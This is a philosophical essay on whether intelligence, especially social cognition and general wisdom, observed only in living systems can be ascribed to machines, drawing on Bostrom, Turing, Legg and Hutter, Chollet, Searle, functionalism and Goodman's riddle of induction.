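# Can intelligence seen only in living systems be ascribed to machines?

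## The question and the argument behind it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that would far outdo even the most gifted people at almost everything the mind is used for. Scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills are all included. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), first drafted in 1997, and it is still in use. The Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety research, still had the 1997 wording when its editors last revised it in December 2024.

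Bostrom set no condition on what the intellect is made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a dish of cultured brain tissue, and he left open whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, in his view, they are not intellects. They can accomplish things that no single person can, but in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The intellect must also excel broadly, so a machine that outdid every physicist but could not tell when it had offended someone would not qualify.

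General wisdom and social skills are the items on the list that are hard to ascribe to machines. General wisdom here means good judgement about hard, uncertain practical matters, including a sense of the limits of one's own knowledge. Social skills depend on social cognition, the capacity to understand, predict and respond to other agents. A capacity is something a system can do reliably across a range of situations, so one good performance does not establish it. When Bostrom wrote, computers already played chess and backgammon about as well as the best humans, but nobody could point to a computer that gave sound advice on a failing marriage or noticed that a colleague was only being polite. All knowledge of these abilities came from studying people and, for social cognition, other animals.

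*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) places the AI researchers who built champion programs for backgammon, chess and go in a tradition that treats intelligence as a competitive reasoning problem for an individual. The survey argues instead that the parts of intelligence unique to humans emerge in social settings and depend on constant interaction with others, both over evolution and in each person's development. Anyone who accepts this can object to Bostrom's list. If wisdom and social understanding developed among living creatures, and nobody has observed them anywhere else, it is fair to ask why we should expect them in a machine.

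### The argument in four steps

Some terms first. A biological system is a living organism, or a part or group of living organisms. An artificial system is one that people build from non-living parts, which today mostly means software running on digital computers. (Bostrom's dish of brain tissue therefore counts as biological, and the argument leaves it alone.)

A complex system has many interacting parts. The parts, their interactions and the behaviour of the whole change over time and with context. A mechanical clock has many parts but is not complex in this sense, because each gear will do next year what it does today. A brain is complex. By Bostrom's rough figures, it has a hundred billion neurons with five thousand connections each, and those connections change as it learns. Complexity is a separate property from life, since the weather is complex but not alive.

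With that in hand, the objection runs as follows:

1. People have observed social cognition and general wisdom only in biological complex systems.
2. Someone who has seen a capacity in one kind of system may ascribe it to another kind only on evidence that it carries over.
3. For artificial systems, that evidence is missing.
4. So nobody can yet ascribe intelligence in this broad sense to artificial systems.

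The phrase "in this broad sense" depends on an unstated premise that intelligence includes social cognition and general wisdom, as it does on Bostrom's list. Someone who defines intelligence more narrowly, say as skill at solving well-posed problems, can accept the first three steps and still call a chess program intelligent.

Steps 1 and 3 make different points, because evidence that a capacity carries over to machines can be direct or indirect. Direct evidence would be an artificial system that reliably shows the capacity. Indirect evidence would be a good reason to think that whatever produces the capacity in brains can also work in silicon, and someone could have that reason before anyone had built the machine.

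Bostrom's own case in 1998 was indirect. He multiplied the number of neurons in the brain by the connections per neuron, the average signals per second (about a hundred) and the bits per signal (about five), and got roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina and got a lower estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>. Bostrom argued that computers would reach that range, and that the software could come from copying the brain's learning rules, giving the network a suitable starting structure and feeding it plenty of sensory input. Wisdom and social skills would presumably develop along with everything else. To show that the starting structure need not be very elaborate, he cited work on newborn ferrets. When experimenters routed visual signals to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that region became sensitive to visual features.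 If one region of cortex can learn the function of another, perhaps nobody has to design a separate component for judgement.

This is real evidence, but a sceptic can fairly point out its limits. The ferret's cortex is living tissue. Moravec's figure extrapolates from edge detection in the retina to the entire mind. Bostrom himself called the step from neurons to simple standardized substitutes "a good bet". In a 2008 postscript, he also put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

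### Where the argument comes from

The four steps are a reconstruction rather than any particular author's argument, but the ideas in them are old. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed judging machines by their conversation, argued against people who grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include being kind, being friendly, having a sense of humour and telling right from wrong, which comes close to the two capacities at issue here.

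Turing noticed that people who made this claim seldom supported it, and he guessed at where it came from. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, each does one narrow job, and each is useless for a slightly different one, so the person concludes that machines are necessarily like that. Turing thought the sample far too small, and he compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits came from the tiny storage of the machines people had met.

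A related but more careful argument appears a few pages later. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". The physicist Douglas Hartree commented in 1949 that this did not rule out a machine that could think for itself, though the machines built or planned in Lovelace's day did not seem to have that property. Turing agreed, and noted that Hartree had not said those machines lacked the property. Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe they had it, but it did not show that they lacked it. Turing thought they might well have had it in a sense, because the Engine was a universal computer and, with enough storage and speed, could have imitated any other digital machine that had it.

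### Three claims that people run together

Most disputes on this subject mix an observation, a demand for evidence and a claim of impossibility. They need different kinds of support.

The observation is that only living things have shown social cognition and general wisdom. It describes the record up to a given date, and one well-tested artificial counterexample would make it false. AI enthusiasts have readily granted something like it. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, counted "social intuition" and wisdom as parts of intelligence and called the brain "the one physical system already known to be capable of general intelligence". He then discussed how machines might still achieve general intelligence.

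Under the demand for evidence, nobody may assume that a new kind of system has these capacities. This is a rule about what to believe, and no experiment can confirm or refute it. People defend it by showing that it guides inference well in other fields, and attack it by showing that it is too strict or that its defenders apply it to machines but not elsewhere. The rule also applies to denials, since a person who lacks evidence that a machine has a capacity may equally lack evidence that it does not. Experiments can supply the evidence, but its amount and the range of tasks it covers matter. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an excellent score on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not warrant belief in broader capacities, and that a few bizarre mistakes on easy tasks do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

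The impossibility claim is that nothing non-living could ever have these capacities. The failures of existing machines, however many, can't establish this. The claim needs a principle that rules out every artificial system, including those nobody has designed yet. That principle could come from mathematics, physics or an account of what the capacity is. The claim's serious defenders know this. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue from the mathematics of complex systems, and Jaeger (2023) argues from the fact that living systems manufacture themselves. Landgrebe and Smith even number their premises, but their conclusion that human-level artificial intelligence is impossible is much stronger than step 4, which is qualified by "yet".

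A single success would in principle refute the impossibility claim, but its defenders can always deny that the success was genuine. Turing complained that describing how a machine might do something it supposedly couldn't do rarely impressed anyone, because people felt that the method, being mechanical, must be "really rather base". Someone who rejects every mechanical performance on that ground has moved from the question of what a system can reliably do to the question of what it is.

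In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly moves from asking for evidence to making a separate claim about materials. He first lists "We can make human intelligence in silicon" among five assumptions that might turn out to be true but so far have no evidence behind them. Asking for evidence was reasonable at the time. Later he holds that the only way to get very human-like thought is to run it on very human-like wet tissue, because computers built from very different materials can match each other only if one ignores limits of time and memory. Whether or not that reason is good, the lack of evidence he began with does not support this second claim.

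### A poll from 2016

In March 2016 the AAAI, an American association of AI researchers, polled its fellows anonymously on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes general wisdom and social skills, and asked 193 fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Eighty replied, a response rate of 41%.

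| Answer | Share | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni took the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5% of the respondents placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon", his own gloss on "more than 25 years". Within weeks, the political scientist Dafoe and the computer scientist Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" and had not meant that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. They wrote that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence inevitable. That also stretches the data, since expecting something is weaker than thinking it inevitable, but they were right to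 reject Etzioni's reading of "more than 25 years".

Even in 2016, the poll revealed little about the four-step argument, because nobody asked the fellows for their reasons. Some of the twenty who answered "never" may have thought such a machine impossible, and others may have thought that people would choose not to build it. The replies also don't show whether the fellows saw wisdom, social skills or scientific creativity as the obstacle. The poll is now out of date as well, since AI has moved from programs that mastered a single board game to general-purpose language models that converse, write software and prove new theorems. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument by four researchers in *Nature* that generally intelligent artificial systems already exist.

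### The machines now in question

If those researchers are right, step 3 is out of date, and perhaps step 1 is too. They are referring mainly to large language models.

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software cuts a text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce text as long as a whole essay.

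Training sets the weights. In the first and longest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, and have it predict each next token. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the penalty, and the training software adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. In 1998 Bostrom remarked that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that, but developers now use it on networks with hundreds of billions of weights.

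After this stage, a model does little more than continue text. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and on ratings of its answers by people or other models. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming with checkable answers, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, but its behaviour still varies greatly with the text it is given.

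Models with this later training usually write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In the trace, a model may break a problem into parts, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Each new token depends on everything before it, so this work can improve the final answer. But the model generates the trace token by token like any other text, and can leave out something that determined the answer, so the trace isn't necessarily a transcript of the model's thinking.

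## Whether intelligence depends on what a system does or on what it is made of

Two people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree on whether it is intelligent, because they define intelligence differently. Some definitions are based on performance, so a system is intelligent to the degree that it succeeds at things, by whatever means. Others require the system to reach its results in a certain way or to be a certain kind of thing. Step 3 of the argument claims that evidence of intelligence in machines is missing. Experiments can decide whether this is right if intelligence is defined by performance, but under some of the other definitions no experiment could be relevant.

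### Counting only results

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that could place people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale. They summarized various experts' informal definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote that as a formula.

In their set-up, an environment and an agent take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent sends back an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward when it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always "one", which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent works that out from the results and changes its guess. The two sides exchange only observations, rewards and actions, so the agent can be a program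 or a person at a keyboard.

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
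- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards over all the environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

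Suppose there were only two environments, one simple and one more complex.

| Environment | K | Weight | V | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| More complex | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.00625 |

The agent scores 0.23125, and 97% of that comes from the simple environment. An agent with the two rewards swapped would score 0.078125, about a third as much.

Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally, because nobody can give infinitely many of them equal weight. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answers 10, although a polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. Υ also depends on how widely a system does well. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low Υ, since it would get a lot of reward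 in one fairly complex environment and next to none elsewhere. By Legg and Hutter's reckoning, a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would have a higher Υ.

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, Υ, has no term for what a system is made of. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and would count even an impossibly large lookup table as intelligent if it performed well enough. They argue that if understanding, consciousness or emotion affects performance in some environment, Υ already reflects it, and that otherwise it is irrelevant to their goal of building powerful machines.

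This definition doesn't guarantee that machines will score well. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone proved an upper limit on Υ for feasible machines, and people scored above it, that would show that something in human beings goes beyond computation. A sceptic could make that case, but would need both the proof and measurements of human scores.

The formula has well-known faults, most of them in the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link to decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the simpler ones determines nearly the whole score. The choice of reference machine is a worse problem. A different machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected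 to be small for reasonable machines, but even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that with a suitably chosen reference machine, any policy that a computer can follow, even repeating a single action forever, scores as close to the maximum as one likes. On some machines, AIXI, the theoretical agent that is supposed to have the highest possible score, scores close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone finds a natural reference machine. The measure is also hard to apply because no program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe building a practical test from the formula as "not straightforward".

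These are good reasons not to rank a person and a program by Υ, but they don't justify adding a term for what each is made of. Landgrebe and Smith (2021) raise an objection closer to biology in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, where they find the measure too weak to capture even an insect. They say that μ is static, so it can't represent a predator that watches its prey and follows it through changing surroundings. That seems mistaken, because in Legg and Hutter's set-up the next observation depends on everything the agent has done. Turning to look at the prey is an action, and the new view is its result.

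Their stronger objection is that adding up rewards step by step can't reproduce what a fruit fly encounters in nature. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe doesn't provide rewards, and that people interpret events as good or bad internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they included it in the environment for convenience.

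### Counting how well a system learns

A more basic objection is that results are the wrong thing to measure. The AI researcher Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can reach any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could presumably have learned other things just as well. A chess program may have no such ability and owe its skill to the intelligence of the researchers who made it.

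Chollet thinks sceptics are often right to stop calling an ability intelligent as soon as a machine has it, though they are commonly criticised for doing so. Intelligence can be inferred from skill in people because of how people acquire skills, but the inference fails for a system that acquired them differently.

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, its experience, and how far the tasks go beyond what it has practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they weren't told about beforehand, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. His test, a set of grid puzzles called ARC, assumes only knowledge that he takes to be innate in people: that the world contains objects and that some of them are agents with goals, along with basic ideas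 of number and geometry.

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks that a measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range we can use for now. He uses humans as the standard of comparison but doesn't limit intelligence to them. He formally describes an intelligent system as an internal state, a function that produces programs for particular tasks, and a rule for updating the state after feedback. Neurons or chips could implement all of these. So his definition takes into account how a system acquires a skill but doesn't specify what the system must be made of.

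Chollet's measure of intelligence has to correct for priors, and he counts innate social intuition among them. This includes theory of mind, which means representing what others believe, want and intend and using that to predict or explain what they do. Some of the ease with which people understand one another would then be a head start from evolution, and a machine that had to learn this ability from scratch would deserve some allowance for that.

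*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning, Chollet's definition of intelligence, as one manifestation of it, but doubts that it covers the whole intuitive notion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance definitions may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while Chollet's may be so narrow that his benchmark measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

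What a system is made of can also affect how much energy it needs to learn. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) divides the useful structure that a system gains while learning by the energy it dissipates. To compare systems that run at different temperatures, it multiplies the gain in bits by the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit at the system's temperature. The result has no units, so a brain and a data centre can be scored on the same scale, though the brain might score far higher. A model scores zero while its weights are fixed, which the paper takes to mean that it has stopped learning, not that it has no intelligence.

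### Definitions with life written into them

In a 1928 book on the place of human beings in nature, the German philosopher Max Scheler wrote that a living being behaves intelligently when it responds to a new situation suddenly and fittingly, without trying things out first. The situation must be new to both the species and the individual, which excludes instinct and habit. The response must not depend on the number of earlier attempts, and the task must come from one of the creature's drives, such as hunger. Because Scheler thought only an intelligent being can be foolish, he also counted foolish behaviour that visibly aims at the goal but misses it.

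Scheler had in mind Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, which pulled in fruit from outside the cage with sticks, wire, straw and a blanket fetched from where they slept. He thought some of this was real, if simple, intelligence, while many psychologists put it down to memory and instinct.

Scheler's definition starts with the words "a living being". Read literally, it means that no machine can behave intelligently, whatever it does. "Only organisms are intelligent" then becomes true by definition, like "only unmarried men are bachelors", and teaches us nothing about machines. Scheler chose the wording deliberately. *Zur Standardkritik an Schelers Anthropologie und ihren Grenzen* (Wunsch, 2011) explains that he thought all living things, even plants, and only living things have a mental side. He made practical intelligence the fourth and highest level of life, after a basic urge, instinct and associative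 memory. But he was comparing apes with people and had no reason to consider computers, so his wording is not evidence about whether they can be intelligent.

Most of Scheler's definition survives if we replace its noun with "system". A system then behaves intelligently when it responds appropriately, at once and without trial and error, to a situation that is new to it and to its kind. This is a demanding test, and whether a large language model passes it depends partly on details that Scheler never had to settle. A model's training text serves as both the species' inheritance and the individual's experience, so someone would have to establish that the situation is new relative to an enormous body of writing. A reasoning trace that goes through three failed approaches looks like trial and error, but the model makes the errors in its text and not in the world. Disqualifying the model for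 this would probably also disqualify a mathematician who works through failed approaches on a notepad.

The remaining link to biology is the requirement that a system have its own drive. A chimpanzee works on the problem because it wants the banana, whereas a model usually gets its task from a user. Anyone who insists on this requirement would need to explain why the source of a task affects the intelligence of the solution.

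Scheler's view also fits poorly with the claim that only living things can be wise. He thought that animals can prefer one good to another but cannot rank values themselves, such as the useful above the pleasant. Ranking values is much closer to wisdom than fetching fruit is, and he attributed it to what he called spirit, which he placed outside life and even in opposition to it. He still described the beings that have spirit as living, but on his account being alive is not what gives them spirit.

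The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the hard part of intelligence is moving around in a changing environment and sensing it well enough for "the necessary maintenance of life and reproduction". These abilities took most of evolutionary history to develop, and he thought reasoning and language would be fairly simple once they were in place. Landgrebe and Smith, whose impossibility argument relies on both men, treat the quoted phrase as a definition of basic intelligence, but Brooks used it to set a goal for his robots. Elsewhere he preferred to say informally that intelligence is the sort of thing people do nearly all the time.

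Read literally, "maintenance of life" also excludes machines by definition, since a robot has no life to maintain. But the phrase could also mean that a machine must keep itself running in an environment that nobody has simplified for it, and perhaps build its successors. That is difficult, but one could check whether a robot does it. Brooks was trying to build such robots, so he can hardly have meant the literal reading.

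*A Matter of Time* (2026) expresses this idea as a score. It divides the competence a system gains by the combined data, energy, development and time required, as Chollet might, then multiplies the result by the system's average viability, a measure of how well it maintains the conditions for its own existence. Two systems with a learning efficiency of 0.5 and viabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.45 and 0.05. This is a fairer way to give weight to life than Scheler's, because anyone can see how viability changes the score and dispute whether it should be included. An artificial system with some viability gets some credit. Whether a system must sustain itself, for example through a metabolism, to have a mind at all is a separate dispute.

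### Functionalism

The performance definitions reflect functionalism, the general view that a mental capacity depends on what its states do and not on what they are made of. A turnstile that charges two coins has to be in a different state after the first coin than before it. This state counts as "one coin paid" because a coin brings it about and another coin then opens the gate, whether the turnstile stores it in a lever or in a chip. Functionalists say that hunger, belief and expectation are states of this kind, but with far more connections to inputs, outputs and each other.

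In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If the theory were true, all hungry creatures would have to share the same physical state. Putnam thought the theory was overwhelmingly likely to be false. A single mental state, such as hunger, would refute it if both a mammal and an octopus could have that state but its physical basis differed between them. The thesis that different materials or mechanisms can produce the same capacity is called multiple realizability.

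Jerry Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that economics can have laws about money without a physical definition of it. Money can be shells, banknotes or a signature on a cheque, and no useful physical description covers all of these and nothing else. Fodor thought that psychology is in the same position, with its own laws that hold for whatever plays the right roles. With Ned Block, in 1972, he had also argued that similar minds could evolve with different nervous systems, much as wings have evolved several times.

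If all this is right, step 3 is somewhat weaker, because there is a general reason to expect capacities to carry over from one material to another. Functionalism removes an objection to machines having social cognition, but it doesn't show that any machine has it, or that a digital computer could play the required roles at a practical speed.

Multiple realizability is also partly an empirical claim, and Putnam offered it more as a conjecture than as a finding. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro examined the evidence in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) and found good cases much rarer than philosophers had supposed. They count two systems as a real case only if the systems do the same job in ways that differ in some respect that matters to the job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't qualify, because they pull corks in the same way.

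By that standard, the rewired ferrets that Bostrom cited are weak evidence. Their hearing region developed an organization much like that of normal visual cortex, so it did roughly the same job in roughly the same way, though less well.

Functionalists may also describe function too coarsely. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), distinguishes the broad pattern of which parts influence which from the fine detail of what happens in and between living cells. A computer can reproduce the broad pattern while its fine-grained activity remains very unlike a brain's. Rosa Cao, in *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022), argues that a system's function limits what it can be made of, and that the limits tighten as neuroscientists discover more of what neurons do. Besides passing electrical pulses along fixed connections, neurons release substances such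 as nitric oxide, which drifts through membranes to neighbouring cells and also affects blood flow. A substitute that did all of this, as fast and in as little space, might have to be very like a neuron. One can therefore accept functionalism and still expect only brains to perform a brain's functions.

Functionalists can reply that how much detail matters depends on the capacity in question. No two people have the same brain, and everyone's brain changes from day to day, yet nearly all of us can tell when a friend is annoyed. Details that vary freely among people who share the ability can't be necessary for it. Functionalists can also say that if nitric oxide matters because it affects when neighbouring cells fire, a program can calculate that effect too, given enough time and memory. Cao's point would then be about how much time and memory the program needs, which could still be too much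 to be practical.

I find the most persuasive reply to be

 that a machine need not copy the brain at all. A large language model doesn't imitate neurons in any detail. If it turned out to have social cognition, it would be the kind of case that Polger and Shapiro ask for, the same job done in a relevantly different way, and the shortage of such cases in nature would matter much less. Godfrey-Smith is also concerned mainly with felt experience, and a detail that matters for experience may not matter for predicting what a colleague will do next.

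### Simulated storms and synthetic diamonds

A machine that imitates intelligence perfectly might still not be intelligent. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle also noted that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

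John Haugeland used diamonds to distinguish simulated things from synthetic ones. A simulated diamond is glass or some other stone that looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a factory, but it is a real diamond because it is carbon with the right crystal structure. An artificial thing is therefore fake only if it lacks whatever defines the real thing, which varies from case to case. Daniel Dennett observed that a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour would still be a fake, while anything with the right composition is real vodka, whoever made it. The wine is defined by its origin, vodka by its composition, and other things, such as corkscrews, by what they do.

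In some cases, simulating an activity clearly amounts to performing it. A program that simulates an adding machine and is given 2 and 3 produces 5, so it has added them. People have long played chess by post, and someone who loses to a program has likewise lost a game of chess. Drew McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. His comparison goes further than the chess example supports. The program does play chess, but as Chollet's argument shows, it may lack the ability that a person used to learn the game.

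Digestion requires the right chemistry, which computation can't supply. A simulated stomach breaks down no food, however accurate the program. But digestion doesn't require a living body, since researchers have built artificial guts that digest food using vessels, acid and enzymes. Showing that a capacity is more than computation therefore doesn't by itself show that it is biological.

Searle's simulated storm gets nobody wet, but the simulation also produces a real forecast, which people use to decide whether to take an umbrella. The program only simulates the rain, but it actually predicts the weather. In general, a program can duplicate a process defined by a relation between the information coming in and the information going out, but it can only describe a process that consists of moving or transforming matter.

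Much of social cognition looks like forecasting. A prediction that a colleague will resent being corrected in public is information, and it is just as correct if a computer makes it. Responding to people is often a matter of words as well, and a tactful message can really calm someone down. Some responses, such as a hand on the shoulder, need a body, but it could be a robot's. People show wisdom mainly in their judgements, including the judgement that they don't know enough to advise, and these are also information. If a capacity is something a system can do reliably, then social cognition and wisdom are mostly like addition and chess, which computers can actually do.

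People who disagree usually define the capacity differently. "Understanding" another person can mean grasping their situation well enough to explain and predict what they do, or it can mean feeling something of what they feel. Someone who means the feeling will say that a program can simulate sympathy without feeling it, just as it can simulate rain without producing water. Others think the value of wisdom depends on how it was acquired. They value advice on grief from a person who has lost someone, and the same words from a machine would lack the experience that made them worth having. Both views are reasonable, but they require feeling or personal history in addition to good judgement, and a machine could judge well without either.

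Legg and Hutter would answer that if feeling or experience improves how a system deals with people, lacking it will affect the system's performance. Searle would answer that understanding is a fact about the man in the room, whether or not it affects his performance. The two replies are compatible if Legg and Hutter are talking about what a system can do and Searle about what goes on inside it. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute the lack of agreement to the lack of a convention. They say that we classify some artefacts by their behaviour and others by their origin, and that we have no convention yet for artificial minds.

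## What follows from having seen a capacity only in living things

Even if people adopted such a convention and judged artificial minds by what they do, a sceptic could still object that, until very recently, every creature anyone had seen guess a rival's intentions or give sound advice was alive. This record doesn't by itself show that life makes these capacities possible, because an unbroken record, however long, may or may not be a good guide to new cases.

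### Copper and third sons

In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture from the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to tell good regularities from useless ones. He compared the generalization that all copper conducts electricity with one of the same logical form, that all the men in the lecture room are third sons. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in the room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the others are. Goodman called the generalization about copper lawlike and held that only lawlike generalizations gain support from their instances. He also called them projectible, because we can project them from cases we have seen to cases we haven't.

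The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out that lawlike generalizations, unlike accidental ones, also cover cases that never arise. It is a law that copper conducts electricity, so a wooden spoon would conduct if it were made of copper. But if everyone in a lecture room happens to have two older brothers, a stranger would not acquire two by walking in. The question here is whether a machine as intricate as a brain, if built in 1850, would have lacked social understanding. Anyone who answers yes is already assuming that biology is necessary, which the record was supposed to establish.

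Goodman's best-known example uses an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it was examined before a certain time and was green, or if it was not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support predicting that the first emerald examined afterwards will be green and that it will be grue, which would make it blue. Goodman also defined "bleen", with the colours reversed. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject it.

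The same construction works for minds. Every system in which people had observed social cognition by 1930 was alive. Every one was also "alive or electronic", and every one was on Earth. Nobody thinks being on Earth is a requirement, since a child born on Mars could presumably still tell when its mother was angry. "Alive" and "alive or electronic" fit the observations equally well and differ only in whether they include the machines in dispute.

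Goodman's solution was to favour the words that people have used most in past predictions, which he called the best entrenched. By that rule, "alive" is much better entrenched than "alive or electronic". A more serious rival to the sceptic's generalization is that anything with the right kind of information-processing network has social cognition, whatever its material. Neuroscientists routinely make predictions from networks, so this vocabulary is well entrenched too. Goodman classed conflicting hypotheses as nonprojectible when both fit the observations and neither had the better-entrenched terms. Both generalizations seem nonprojectible on the record up to 1930.

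Goodman also considered whether knowledge of other cases could help us decide which generalizations to trust. We trust the generalization that copper conducts electricity partly because iron conducts and rubber doesn't, so each material seems to behave uniformly. We distrust the generalization that everyone in an audience is a third son because other audiences have been mixed. Someone could similarly look at other abilities that people once saw only in living things. Machines have since acquired some of these, such as flying and playing chess, but not others, such as growing from an egg. Goodman warned that this approach only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to decide which comparisons are relevant. For example, they would have to decide whether noticing a friend's annoyance is more like playing chess or growing from an egg.

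### The missing comparison

Near the end of the lecture, Goodman remarked that every word his audience had heard so far came before the final sentence. He hoped this did not lead them to expect that every word still to come would also precede it. The pattern held only because he checked before reaching that sentence. Anyone who noted in 1930 that only living things had social cognition was in much the same position, since nobody had yet built anything that might have been an exception.

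Statisticians call two factors confounded when they occur together, so that an observer can't tell which one produces an effect. Apes and crows are alive, but they also have large networks of adjustable connections that take in information about their surroundings and learn from it. Sorting the familiar cases by both factors shows which combination of the two is missing.

| | Large network that learns | No such network |
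|---|---|---|
| **Alive** | Apes, crows: social cognition | Grass: none |
| **Not alive** | No examples before computers | Rocks, clocks: none |

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam point out in *What is intelligent life?* that grasses have flourished all over the world without planning, so being alive is not enough for intelligence. Rocks and clocks provide very little evidence that life is necessary, because they lack both life and a large network that learns, and we can't tell which lack explains why they aren't intelligent. Observing more of them wouldn't help. Only a non-living system with a large network that learns could separate the two explanations, and none existed before computers.

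Weather is complex, but it was never a strong candidate for nonliving intelligence. A storm doesn't change course because of what a farmer believes, and it has nothing that resembles a memory of how the farmer behaved last year. People do say that the weather has a mind of its own, and the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *Intelligence in the Universe*, takes the phrase seriously enough to ask what else true intelligence would involve. Desmond and Haslam mention volcanoes and earthquakes, which people attributed to moody gods until they could explain them.

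Behaviour leaves almost no fossils, so *Evolution of Brains and Computers* suggests studying "synthetic minds", which are neural networks or robots engineered to evolve, as an alternative to comparing species. Such systems would also fill the empty cell in the table.

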